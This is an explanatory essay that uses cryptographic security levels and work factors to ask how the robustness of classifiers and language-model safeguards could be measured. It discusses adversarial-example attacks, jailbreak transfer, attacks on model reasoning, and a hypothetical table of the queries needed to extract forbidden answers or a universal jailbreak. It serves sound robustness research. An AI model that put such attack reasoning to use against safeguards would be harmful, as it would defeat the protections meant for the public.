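# Security levels and work factors as a way to state how robust a classifier is

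## What does 128-bit security mean, and why compare a classifier with a cipher?

Cryptographers use a security level to state how hard a scheme is to break. They count the operations needed by the most efficient known attack and write the count as a power of two, so "128-bit security" means that a break takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Machine learning has no such number. Researchers who test how well an image classifier or a language model's safeguards resist attack mostly report how often their attacks succeeded, which doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. A few people who know both fields have compared the two kinds of figure, usually to show how far machine learning has to go. Whether a classifier could have a security level at all depends on what the number means for a cipher.

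### Keys and key search

A cipher turns a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. Designers normally publish the method and keep only the key secret. The key is a string of bits that only the sender and the receiver hold. AES-128, a cipher in everyday use on the internet, has a 128-bit key, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who has intercepted enough scrambled text can always try one key after another until the result makes sense, which cryptographers call exhaustive key search. On average the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them, but the usual convention ignores this factor of two.

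The work factor W is the amount of work an attacker must do to achieve a specified break, in this case recovering the key. The security level in bits is its base-2 logarithm, s = log₂ W, so each additional bit doubles the work. A 128-bit key gives a security level of at most 128 bits, because exhaustive search finds the key in at most 2¹²⁸ trials. A better attack can lower the level. If someone found a way to recover AES-128 keys in 2¹⁰⁰ operations, the security level would fall to 100 bits even though the keys would still be 128 bits long.

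The official term is *security strength*, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry that collects the definitions from its own publications. They agree that S bits of strength means it takes roughly 2 to the power S operations to break a system, but they differ on what counts as an operation. One counts executions of the cipher itself, and another counts "basic operations of some sort". If trying a key takes a thousand machine steps, the two counts differ by about 10 bits. That difference hardly matters at 128 bits, but it does when the work required is close to the limit of what computers can do.

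Today's largest scientific supercomputers do about 10¹⁸ operations a second. If each operation tried one key, which is a generous assumption, such a machine would try 2⁴⁰ keys (about 1.1 × 10¹²) in about a millionth of a second. Trying 2⁸⁰ keys (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) would take 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys would take 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, which is nearly 11 trillion years, or close to 800 times the age of the universe. A million such machines working together would still take 11 million years.

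Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many machine-learning defences, gave a rougher scale in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview with Cognitive Revolution. He said that a determined person can perform 2⁶⁰ operations on their own machine, that 2⁷⁰ is probably feasible with real effort, and that 2⁸⁰ is perhaps within reach of a nation. NIST no longer considers 80 bits of security sufficient.

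Cryptographers worry about attacks before they become practical. In the same interview, Carlini explained that they would call AES-128 broken if somebody could recover the key in 2¹²⁷ time, even though this would only halve the work and the attack would still take far too long to carry out. They would do so because attacks only get better. He also pointed out that AES has no general proof of security, and that trust in it rests on some 25 years of failed attempts by the best people to break it.

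### Shannon's work characteristic

The practice of rating a cipher by the work needed to break it goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. According to the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015), the paper grew out of a technical report that Shannon wrote in 1945, which was confidential at the time.

Shannon first asked what an enemy with unlimited time could learn, and found that such an enemy can break ordinary ciphers with little intercepted text. With simple substitution, where each letter of the alphabet stands for another, about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to fix a single solution. Finding that solution takes far more work for some ciphers than for others, so Shannon defined the *work characteristic* W(N) as the average work, "measured say in man hours", needed to determine the key from N intercepted letters,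 averaged over all messages and keys. As N grows, W(N) falls towards a floor where extra text no longer helps. A good practical cipher keeps W(N) high for as many letters as its users will send under one key, so that the enemy either gives up or finishes after the message has stopped mattering.

Shannon treated the design of ciphers as a game with two moves. The designer chooses a system, then the codebreaker learns of the choice and picks a method of attack. The value of the game is the average work that this method needs, so the designer tries to "maximize the minimum amount of work the enemy must do". Shannon warned that resisting all the standard methods was not enough, because many systems that did so were later broken by new ones. Today's security level still describes the least work an attack needs, but in operations instead of man-hours. Nobody knows the true minimum, so in practice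 the level is based on the attack that needs the least work among those published so far.

One of Shannon's examples is relevant to classifiers. A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys. Shannon calculated that an electronic device trying one key every microsecond would take about 3 × 10¹² years to find the right one. (He took 26! to be 2 × 10²⁶. The correct figure is about twice as large, which doubles the time.) The machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would take a little over six years. Yet people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper because they don't search key by key. They guess one letter, check the guess against how often that letter occurs in English, and rule out an enormous group of keys at once. Shannon called this kind of attack "the crucial weakness of most ciphering systems". He calculated that if every test could split the remaining keys into two equal halves,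 88 tests would be enough. An attacker therefore needs either 10²⁶ trials or 88 for the same set of keys, depending on whether a wrong guess reveals anything about the right answer.

### Classifiers and their attackers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives the examples of labeling an image as a cat or a dog, a review as good or bad, and a file as malware or benign. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are functions with many parameters, called weights, that are adjusted during training.

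An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong, typically a picture altered so slightly that a person would see no difference. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (David Evans, 2018) distinguished two kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, usually a limited number of times. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack works.

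A language model's safeguards fail in a related way when a prompt, called a jailbreak, gets the model to carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse.

Cryptographers use a security game to specify precisely what an attacker receives, may do and must achieve. Carlini (2021), in *Deep Learning*, described the adversarial example as such a game. The attacker receives a network f and an input x, and must find a new input x′ that is close to x and that f classifies incorrectly. "Close" is the only term in this game that isn't exact. The robustness figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds.

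White-box access also gives the attacker the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each part of the input would change the model's output. This is the kind of partial information that let Shannon's codebreaker succeed with 88 tests. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may move each number one step up, one step down or leave it alone, there are about 2⁴⁸⁶⁹ altered pictures to choose from, far more than the number of possible AES keys. But Evans reported a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 that needed 82 iterations on average. The size of the search space gives no protection, because very many of the altered pictures fool the classifier and the gradient points towards them. Gradients matter for language models too. In Ege Cakar's paraphrased record of a Harvard seminar, a student asked how much gradients had helped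 in one jailbreak attack, and Carlini answered that they helped a lot, though attacks built on one model also worked on others between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

A classifier can also differ from a cipher in what the attacker knows. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, since its users must expect him to find it out eventually, but does not know the key. He remarked that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy at all. A classifier likewise has no secrecy when the attacker holds its weights, so any remaining difficulty must lie in the search for a successful attack. This weakens the comparison, but it still holds, because hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint, often have no key either, and cryptographers still rate them by the work of finding two files with the same fingerprint.

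### Success probabilities in three fields

In remarks recorded by the US National Academies, the machine-learning security researcher Nicolas Papernot compared machine learning with cryptography because both can largely be expressed mathematically. He thought this made principled defences possible, whereas defending ordinary computer systems becomes an arms race. Carlini was more guarded in an interview with Cognitive Revolution. He said that a cipher only has to resist attack, whereas a model has to be useful first, and he thought any analogy between fields probably leaves out more than it captures.

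Near the end of his 2018 talk, Evans compared the state of the art in cryptography, system security (the protection of ordinary software and networks) and adversarial machine learning. For each field, he listed the attack success probability it works with, how it describes attackers, and the role of proofs. Carlini (2019) reused the probabilities, with credit, in the talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, and added the point at which each field considers a scheme broken.

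| Field | Success probability (Evans) | Attackers (Evans) | Proofs (Evans) | Meant to hold at (Carlini) | Broken at (Carlini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | information-theoretic, resource-bounded | required | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| System security | 2⁻³² | capabilities, motivations, rationality | common | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Adversarial machine learning | 2⁰, or 2⁻¹ with an asterisk | white-box, black-box | "making progress?" | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

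Researchers in system security aim to hold an attacker's chance of success to one in 4.3 billion (2⁻³²) and abandon a defence when it reaches about one in a million. Cryptographers abandon a design once the attacker's chance has doubled, even though it is still unimaginably small. In machine learning, a doubling from 2⁻¹ (a coin toss) to 2⁰ (certainty) is the whole difference between a respectable defence and none. When Carlini and his colleagues re-tested 13 published defences, the attacker's chance of success was roughly 2⁰. Evans's slide has no derivation for any of its figures, and the 2⁻³² in particular is best taken as an order of magnitude.

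All of these are probabilities, not amounts of work. For a cipher the difference is small, because each guess at the key takes about one operation. A single random guess at a 128-bit key is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and an attacker who makes q different guesses succeeds with probability q/2¹²⁸, so the work factor can be calculated from the probability. Carlini has used both, describing the break as a probability of 2⁻¹²⁷ in his slides and as a time of 2¹²⁷ in his interview.

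The machine-learning row does not convert like this. There, 2⁻¹ means that an attack had fooled the model on about half of the test pictures by the time the evaluators stopped it. A defence that fails on half its pictures after a hundred steps and one that fails on half only after a trillion both get 2⁻¹. The probability is also taken over pictures rather than secret keys, so an attacker who fails on one picture may fail on it every time and do better to pick another. In an interview with Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that to him as an attacker, a defence with 70 percent accuracy under attack means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of four works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Cryptographers have also had to settle how to combine work and success probability properly for their own schemes.

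So the comparison leaves open whether anyone could also state how much work an attack takes. Researchers do count it for particular attacks. The same talk by Evans included a black-box attack that needed 60,378 queries on average for a CIFAR-10 picture and a white-box attack that needed 82 iterations. The two ran under different limits on how far the picture could change. As base-2 logarithms these counts are about 16 bits and 6 bits, but queries and iterations are different units of work. The averages also cover a wide spread, which matters because an attacker who is free to choose the picture can pick an easy one. The 20 easiest pictures took 15,795 queries each in the black-box attack and fewer than 4 iterations in the white-box one.

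### "Pre-Shannon"

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the young field reminded him in many ways of cryptanalysis in the 1990s, with so little known that newcomers could easily publish. Carlini had considered the same parallel in 2019 and answered "Maybe not". He gave the list of success probabilities as his first reason and a set of pictures as his second, then placed the field at an earlier stage with the line "We are crypto pre-Shannon".

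Carlini's pictures explain what he meant. They showed an original image next to different altered versions that all had an L2 distortion of 75. L2 distortion is the straight-line distance between two images when each is treated as a list of numbers. Researchers commonly use it to decide whether an altered image is still "close" to the original. The versions were equally close by this measure, but the changes were plainly different. On this reading, he was complaining that the field lacked a sound definition of what the attacker must achieve, a deeper problem than weak defences. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, understood him in much the same way. He asked whether machine learning could get descriptions of the attacker as precise as cryptography's, and proofs of strong security against such attackers, and described the current state as "Pre-Shannon". Two years later Carlini,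 in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, kept the claim and added a third reason for doubting the parallel with the 1990s, which was that models also fail on ordinary new images that no attacker has altered.

Shannon could write down W(N) because he had already specified the enemy's goal, which was to find the key. Anyone could check whether the enemy had found it.

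## Why do cryptographers state security at a fixed key size?

A security level describes one scheme at one key size. Much of theoretical cryptography instead treats a scheme as an infinite family, with one member for each key length, and studies how fast attacks get harder as the keys get longer. The two kinds of claim can conflict for the same scheme, as they publicly did in November 2026 over encryption that much of the web already uses. The choice is narrower for a classifier, because a trained network has no key length to increase.

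### Security in the limit

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the first formal definitions of secure encryption in the early 1980s, and most theorists since have followed their style. Let k be the security parameter, usually the key length. An attacker is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in k, such as k³ or 50k⁷. A scheme is asymptotically secure if, for every efficient attacker and every exponent c, there is a size k₀ beyond which the attacker's advantage stays below 1/kᶜ. Theorists call an advantage that shrinks this fast *negligible*.

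The advantage measures how much better the attacker does than blind guessing. In one standard game, the attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. A hidden coin toss decides whether the replies always encrypt the first message in each pair or always the second, and the attacker tries to determine which. The advantage is the probability that the attacker answers "second" when the second messages are encrypted, minus the probability that it answers "second" when the first messages are. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always correct.

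With this definition, theorists don't have to specify the machine, the programming language or any constant factor, but k₀ can be any size. If the best attack on a scheme takes 2^(k/100) steps, the scheme can count as secure because 2^(k/100) eventually exceeds every polynomial, yet at k = 128 the attack takes between two and three steps. An attack that takes k⁵⁰ steps would make a scheme insecure by the same definition, even though at k = 128 it takes 2³⁵⁰ steps, more than anyone will ever perform.

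### Time, queries and advantage

In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) compared defining security only in the limit of large keys to caring only whether a problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most of the study of algorithms begins once a problem is known to be in P. They instead described each scheme by an advantage function, which gives the largest advantage any attacker can reach within running time t and q queries. A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no attacker within those bounds gets an advantage above ε.

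They counted queries separately from time, because genuine encryptions are usually harder for an attacker to obtain than computing time. They also included the length of the attacker's program in t, so that storing a huge table of ready-made answers in the program would increase t.

Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, thought that the asymptotic style had kept proofs out of practical use. Practitioners want to know "how many cycles of adversary computation can the scheme withstand", and "polynomial" is no answer. The article's main example is the CBC MAC, a method that uses a cipher to compute a short tag for each message, so that the receiver can tell if someone has altered it. An attacker who has seen q tagged messages, each n blocks long, can forge a new tag with probability at most

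ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2ˡ

where l is the cipher's block length in bits and ε is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with comparable effort. Take a cipher with 64-bit blocks, messages of 16 blocks, and an ε small enough to ignore. After a million messages (2²⁰) the bound is about one in 22,000. After 134 million (2²⁷) it is 75 percent, which is no protection worth having. With 128-bit blocks and the same 134 million messages it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. An asymptotic theorem would have called the method secure and left the user to find out about the 134 million messages some other way.

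The bound is also nearly tight. Bellare cites a known attack that breaks the CBC MAC after about 2^(l/2) messages, which is roughly where the guarantee runs out. When a proof and an attack give about the same number, the work factor is no longer a guess based on the best attack so far, as long as the cipher itself is secure.

Concrete bounds can also rank schemes. Bellare and colleagues analysed two similar encryption schemes, one that starts each message at a random point and one that keeps a running counter. Both are asymptotically secure. But even with a perfect underlying function, the random version gives the attacker an extra advantage of up to m(q − 1)/2ˡ, where m is the total number of blocks encrypted, while the counter version gives none. With 64-bit blocks and 2³⁰ messages of four blocks each, that bound is a quarter.

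### What a loose proof costs

All of these proofs are reductions, which show how to turn any program that breaks the scheme into one that breaks something simpler, such as the cipher inside it or a well-studied mathematical problem. They prove that nobody can break the scheme if nobody can break the simpler thing, not that the scheme is unbreakable. An asymptotic proof allows the conversion to waste any polynomial factor, but in a concrete proof that waste lowers the security level the proof guarantees.

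Suppose an attacker makes q = 2⁴⁰ queries, and the proof works only by guessing in advance which of them will matter. The guess is right once in 2⁴⁰ times, so an attacker who breaks the scheme in time t with probability ε becomes a program that solves the underlying problem in about the same time with probability ε/2⁴⁰. Now assume 128-bit security for the problem, meaning that nobody can solve it in time t with probability above t/2¹²⁸. Then

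ε/2⁴⁰ ≤ t/2¹²⁸, and so ε ≤ t/2⁸⁸.

The proof supports only an 88-bit guarantee. The supercomputer that would need 11 trillion years for 2¹²⁸ operations would finish 2⁸⁸ in about ten years, and a thousand such machines would take under four days.

To get the full 128 bits back, a designer has to start from a problem with 168 bits of security. Bellare pointed out that this means larger keys and a slower scheme. Standards have hardly ever done it, and some losses are too large for it to be practical. One technique for signature schemes starts from a proof about attackers who announce in advance which message they will forge, and extends it to attackers who choose later. It does this by guessing a 256-bit fingerprint of the message, so the scheme has to start with 384 bits of security to keep 128. If the scheme relies on the difficulty of factoring, the numbers to be factored grow from about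 3,000 bits to about 40,000.

A scheme with a loose proof may still be strong, since a better proof might close the gap. But Bellare and colleagues found a loss of security between two definitions of secure encryption that asymptotic theory treats as equivalent, and showed that no better proof could remove it. Cryptographers have also found attacks that exploit such gaps, notably where the attacker can choose among many users and needs to break only one. An attacker who is free to pick the easiest picture to misclassify has a similar opportunity.

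Schemes in wide use have this looseness too. Kyber, which NIST standardised as ML-KEM, is meant to withstand quantum computers. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) noted that Kyber's documentation opens by basing its security on a mathematical problem, but on page 19 describes the theorem linking Kyber's security to that problem as a "non-tight reduction".

### The lattice attack of November 2026

ML-KEM relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the attacker must recover secret numbers from a long list of linear equations that are all slightly wrong. Generic lattices require large keys, so the standards use structured ones, built from components that obey extra algebraic rules. The size of each component is its degree n, and the number of components is the rank k. Kyber's designers reasoned that the best known attacks didn't use the structure,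 so they rated the problem as if it had none.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack that does use the structure. One of its unreleased Claude models found the attack, which needs a quantum computer. The best independent account is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks before publication. It gives the running time for a fixed rank as n^O(log n). This is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

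The attack is useless at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and its sister standard for signatures, ML-DSA, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. NIST meant the smallest ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so the new attack needs more than 2⁸⁰⁰ times as many operations as the old ones, and each quantum operation takes far more resources than an ordinary one. CIRG called the scale "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that outperform others only on inputs too large to ever occur in practice.

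A toy calculation shows how both things can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and the new one takes 2^(16 (log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, with constants chosen to give about 128 bits and just over 1,000 bits at n = 256.

| Degree n | Old attack (bits) | New attack (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,304 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,704 |
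| 65,536 | 32,768 | 4,096 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one just below n = 5,000 and is far faster beyond that, but by then the old attack already has a work factor above 2²⁰⁰⁰, so no one could carry out either. The real crossover is probably at a larger n, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is well under CIRG's estimate. The standards are not moving towards larger n either. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that standardised lattice schemes use fixed degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank k and keeping n at 256, and a higher rank makes the new attack even slower.

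People who read the result asymptotically were nevertheless alarmed. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that these structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", but added that current encryption was in no imminent danger. Three days later, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. The two statements are consistent because Aaronson was describing the whole family of problems, while NIST was describing only its smallest members.

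Strictly, a quasi-polynomial attack doesn't violate the textbook definition of security, which concerns only polynomial-time attackers. But it makes increasing n a less effective way to add security. In the toy formulas, doubling n doubles the bits of security against the old attack. Doubling the bits against the new attack requires raising n from 256 to about 2,500.

Asymptotic results are also early warnings. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever reduce the work needed to break a real system. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, writes that Anthropic has somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the two standards. Much is at stake because ML-KEM protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network operator, usually alongside an older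 algorithm, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level an application can tolerate, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

Other recent results are easy to confuse with this one. CIRG distinguished it from slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices that follow from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, distinguished it from unpublished weaknesses in older cryptography. It also differs from the July 2026 attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on weakened forms of AES, which Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes. The HAWK attack effectively halved the strength of keys at their actual size.

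### A network has no key length

A trained classifier is a single function with fixed weights. It has no parameter that can grow without limit, so an asymptotic claim about it is meaningless. A computer could in principle try every possible CIFAR-10 picture, all 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ of them, and asymptotic analysis would count this as a constant amount of work because the problem's size is fixed.

The concrete form suits classifiers much better. One could claim that an attacker who spends at most 2⁶⁰ floating-point operations and 10,000 queries on a randomly drawn picture will find an adversarial example with probability at most 1 percent. Nobody can prove such a claim today for a network of useful size, but it has a definite meaning and an attack could refute it.

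Choosing a cipher's key randomly matters because it means no program can have the answer built in. A published network is fixed, so for any one picture with an adversarial example, there is a trivial program that prints that example. A strict concrete definition covers every program, including those that nobody knows how to write. Counting program length helps only up to a point, because a program can contain a table of answers. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures of 3,072 bytes each, so a table with an adversarial example for every one of them would fill about 31 million bytes, or about 2²⁵. If such examples exist, no strict claim about those 10,000 pictures can go much beyond 25 bits, whatever the network, and a stronger claim has to be about new pictures.

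### Defender compute as a dial

Cryptographers can tolerate a fixed key size because designers can increase it with little extra computation. AES-256 runs 14 rounds of scrambling where AES-128 runs 10, so encryption takes about 40 percent more work, or about a third of one percent per added bit. Exhaustive key search takes 2¹²⁸ times as much work.

A developer can make a model larger, train it longer against attacks, or let it compute longer before each answer. Any of these might make attacks harder, but their value depends on how fast the attacker's work factor *W* grows with the defender's compute *c*. If *W* grows like 2^(*bc*) for some constant *b*, the model has something like a key length. If *W* grows only like a power *c*ᵃ, each doubling of the defender's compute adds only *a* bits of security. With *a* = 1, adding forty bits would take about a trillion times as much compute, so an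 answer that used to cost a tenth of a cent would cost about a billion dollars.

Even a = 1 may be less of an achievement than it looks. A white-box attacker has to run the model on each attempt, so doubling the model's compute doubles the compute per attempt, even if the attack needs as many attempts as before. A study of this question therefore has to report the number of attempts as well as the compute. The defender also spends the extra compute on every honest request, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

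In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more computation on reasoning before they answered, without any extra training against the attacks. In some tests, the models did simple arithmetic while the attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. The researchers also varied the attacker's effort, for example by changing the length of the attacking prompt. In many settings, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

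That is the most encouraging evidence that defenders could have an adjustable setting like key size, but it doesn't yet show how much attacker work each increase in reasoning adds. A success rate near zero against a given set of attacks is little evidence of how much work the next attack would take. Extra reasoning also helped less in the study where the rules about forbidden requests were ambiguous, since an attacker could look for a wording that the rules arguably allowed. Some attacks targeted the reasoning itself, for instance by getting the model to do less of it, whereas an attacker can't make AES use a shorter key.

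Model size and adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it, have a less favourable record. For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe and colleagues turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. The models came from two families, one of which ranged from roughly ten million to 12 billion parameters. Without safety training, the larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to benefit but used more compute.

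Howe and colleagues measured compute on both sides, so their study comes closest of the three to estimating a. The attack success rate rose smoothly with attack compute and showed no sign of a plateau. In every model they studied, extra compute helped the attacker more than extra adversarial training helped the defender. In the notation above, a is below 1, so doubling the defender's training compute adds less than one bit. If their trends continue, much larger models trained this way might eventually favour the defender, but that is an extrapolation, and the lattice result shows how distant such a crossover can be. Still, developers do adversarial training once, not for every answer, so a low value of a matters less here than it would for reasoning.

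*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, published by McDonald and colleagues in October 2025, examines why extra reasoning helps in some cases and not in others. It starts from the observation that the benefit OpenAI had found fades when attackers have gradients or can attack through images. The paper proposes the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis" (RICH), which holds that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input is made of parts that resemble the model's training data. McDonald and colleagues tested this on models that take both images and text. A version of InternVL 3.5 built on a 20-billion-parameter language model gained little robustness from more reasoning. After they hardened the component that processes images, the same increase in reasoning made the model significantly more robust. If they are right, the value of a unit of defender compute depends on how robust the model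 already was, and a developer would have to measure the exchange rate again for each model and each type of attack.

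## What event counts as breaking a classifier or a language model?

The studies of defender compute all measured how often attacks succeeded, but they counted different things as success. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the attacker had to make the model give one particular wrong answer. In the spam tests by Howe and colleagues, any wrong label counted. The outcome that counts as success is called the break event, and the same attack on the same model has a different work factor for each one. Cryptographers settled on their break events decades ago, while machine-learning researchers still use several different ones.

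### Goals for attacking a cipher

An attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover the key, which lets them read everything. A less ambitious goal is to recover a single message without learning the key. The easiest is to tell which of two known messages a ciphertext encrypts, as in the game with the hidden coin toss. Each goal includes the next, because anyone with the key can read a message, and anyone who can read a message can tell it from another. The work factors therefore fall in the same order, with key recovery having the highest. The goals for attacking a signature scheme have a similar order, from recovering the signing key, to forging a signature on a message somebody else has picked, to forging one on some new message, which can be gibberish.

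Definitions of security in cryptography rule out the attacker's easiest goal, which rules out the harder ones as well. Ruling out only key recovery would be too weak, since a cipher that ignored its key and sent every message unchanged would pass, even though anyone could read the messages. A scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext also leaks information. If a trader only ever sends "buy" or "sell", an eavesdropper who has seen one order carried out can recognise all the later ones. Designers can't foresee which small leak will hurt which user, so the definition rules out even small leaks.

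Cryptographers are just as strict about the amount of work. Carlini's example of a 2¹²⁷ attack counts as a break because it refutes the claim that nothing beats trying the keys. AES-128 has been broken in this strict sense since 2011, when Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack that takes about 2¹²⁶·¹ operations. The attack saves less than two bits, and people went on using AES.

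For every cipher, exhaustive search sets an amount of work for attackers to beat. Classifiers have no such baseline, and their developers don't normally say how many operations an attack should take, so an attack that halves the work doesn't disprove any claim they made.

### Goals for attacking a classifier

An attacker's easiest goal is to find any input that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right on 95 percent of ordinary pictures, an attacker needs to try about 20 unaltered ones to find a mistake, which is a work factor of 4.3 bits. Cryptographers usually require a secure system to prevent even the easiest goal. Practically every useful classifier would fail that standard, so a workable definition of a break has to require a harder goal.

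It is harder for an attacker to make the classifier fail on a picture that somebody else has picked, and harder still to make it output a chosen wrong class. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an attack targeted if it must produce a specific wrong class, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Evans gave figures for a handwritten-digit classifier protected by a detector that the attacker knew about. Successful attacks changed the picture by an average L2 distance of 2.80 when any wrong digit would do, and by 4.67 when it had to be the digit the model considered least likely. These distances don't measure the attacker's work, but they show that the two goals aren't equally hard.

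An evaluator can also require success on a stated share or number of pictures, and the work then depends on who chooses them. In Evans's white-box figures for CIFAR-10, 20 random pictures took about 20 times as many iterations as the 20 easiest. An attacker couldn't know the easiest ones in advance, but a simple rule for picking promising pictures came within 22 percent of the iteration count for the easiest 20. With the same attack and the same network, breaking any 20 pictures therefore takes about four bits less work than breaking 20 drawn at random.

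### Who decides the right label?

All these goals depend on someone knowing the right label. Evans called this source of truth an oracle and used it to define adversarial examples. An input that an attacker has altered is an adversarial example if the classifier now gives it the class the attacker wants, but the behaviour that people care about hasn't changed. The altered input needn't resemble the original in any other way.

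This works well for malware, where a computer can serve as the oracle. Evans and his colleagues altered 500 malicious PDF files and opened the results in a virtual machine to check whether they still behaved like the originals. A single alteration was enough to evade the classifier for 162 of the files. The check is part of the attacker's work, since the attacker has to run every candidate.

For pictures, the oracle is human perception, but a long search produces too many candidates to show a person. Most researchers therefore use a distance instead, as in Carlini's security game, and assume that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows. At the workshop where he spoke, Evans counted six papers that used the distance definition and three that used the oracle.

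He had three objections to the distance definition. Every model that draws boundaries between classes has adversarial examples by this standard, because some pictures lie right next to a boundary. The limit on the attacker is unnatural. The definition also gives all adversarial examples equal weight, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

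Gilmer and colleagues pressed the second objection. They defined an adversarial example as an input that an attacker intends to cause a mistake, then listed five possible rules for what the attacker may submit. The strictest allows only changes that nobody could detect. Looser rules require the attacker to preserve the content, to produce something that looks unsuspicious, or only to include a certain thing, such as a cat. The loosest allows any input. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind. The broadcaster loses its fee, but these changes are too large to count as a break under a small distance limit.

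The oracle definition better describes what a defender wants to prevent, but people still use the distance definition because a program can check it with almost no computation. This makes the work of an attack much easier to count.

### Goals for attacking a language model

The least demanding goal for a jailbreak is to get the model to respond to one forbidden request without refusing. The attacker may also need the answer to be correct and usable. A universal jailbreak is a reusable way of prompting that makes the model answer most forbidden requests in a domain. The most demanding goal is to complete the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

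A hypothetical attack shows how much the work required can differ depending on which event counts as a break. Suppose the attack generates prompts automatically, and a typical new prompt gets an answer to a forbidden question one time in 16. Half of the answers are correct. One prompt in 1,024 works on every question in the domain. To find such a prompt, the attacker drops each candidate at its first refusal and confirms the survivor on 50 questions. To do harm, the attacker needs correct answers to eight questions and can check them only by carrying out the whole project.

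| Break event | Average cost | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden answer | 16 queries | 4 |
| One correct answer | 32 queries | 5 |
| A universal jailbreak | about 1,140 queries | 10.2 |
| Completed harm | about 3,200 queries and 256 attempts at the project | 11.6 for the queries, 8 for the attempts |

The attack takes 256 attempts because all eight answers are correct one time in 2⁸. At a month per attempt, that would be 21 years, and the price of the queries would hardly matter. One evaluator could truthfully report that this attack takes 16 queries, and another that it takes 21 years.

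These goals don't imply one another as neatly as the goals of attacking a cipher do. Preventing a model from answering forbidden questions would also prevent correct answers to them. But a universal jailbreak may produce only wrong answers, and a person may do harm with a textbook and no jailbreak. A high work factor for one goal is therefore weak evidence about the work factor for some of the others.

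### Can the attacker tell that it worked?

An attacker who guesses a key can test it by decrypting one block of known text, or two to rule out a coincidence. The test takes almost no computation and is almost never wrong. By contrast, someone who asks a language model for hazardous knowledge usually lacks that knowledge, so they may not be able to tell a right answer from a confident wrong one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging a bomb design takes significant expertise, so it is hard even for human evaluators.

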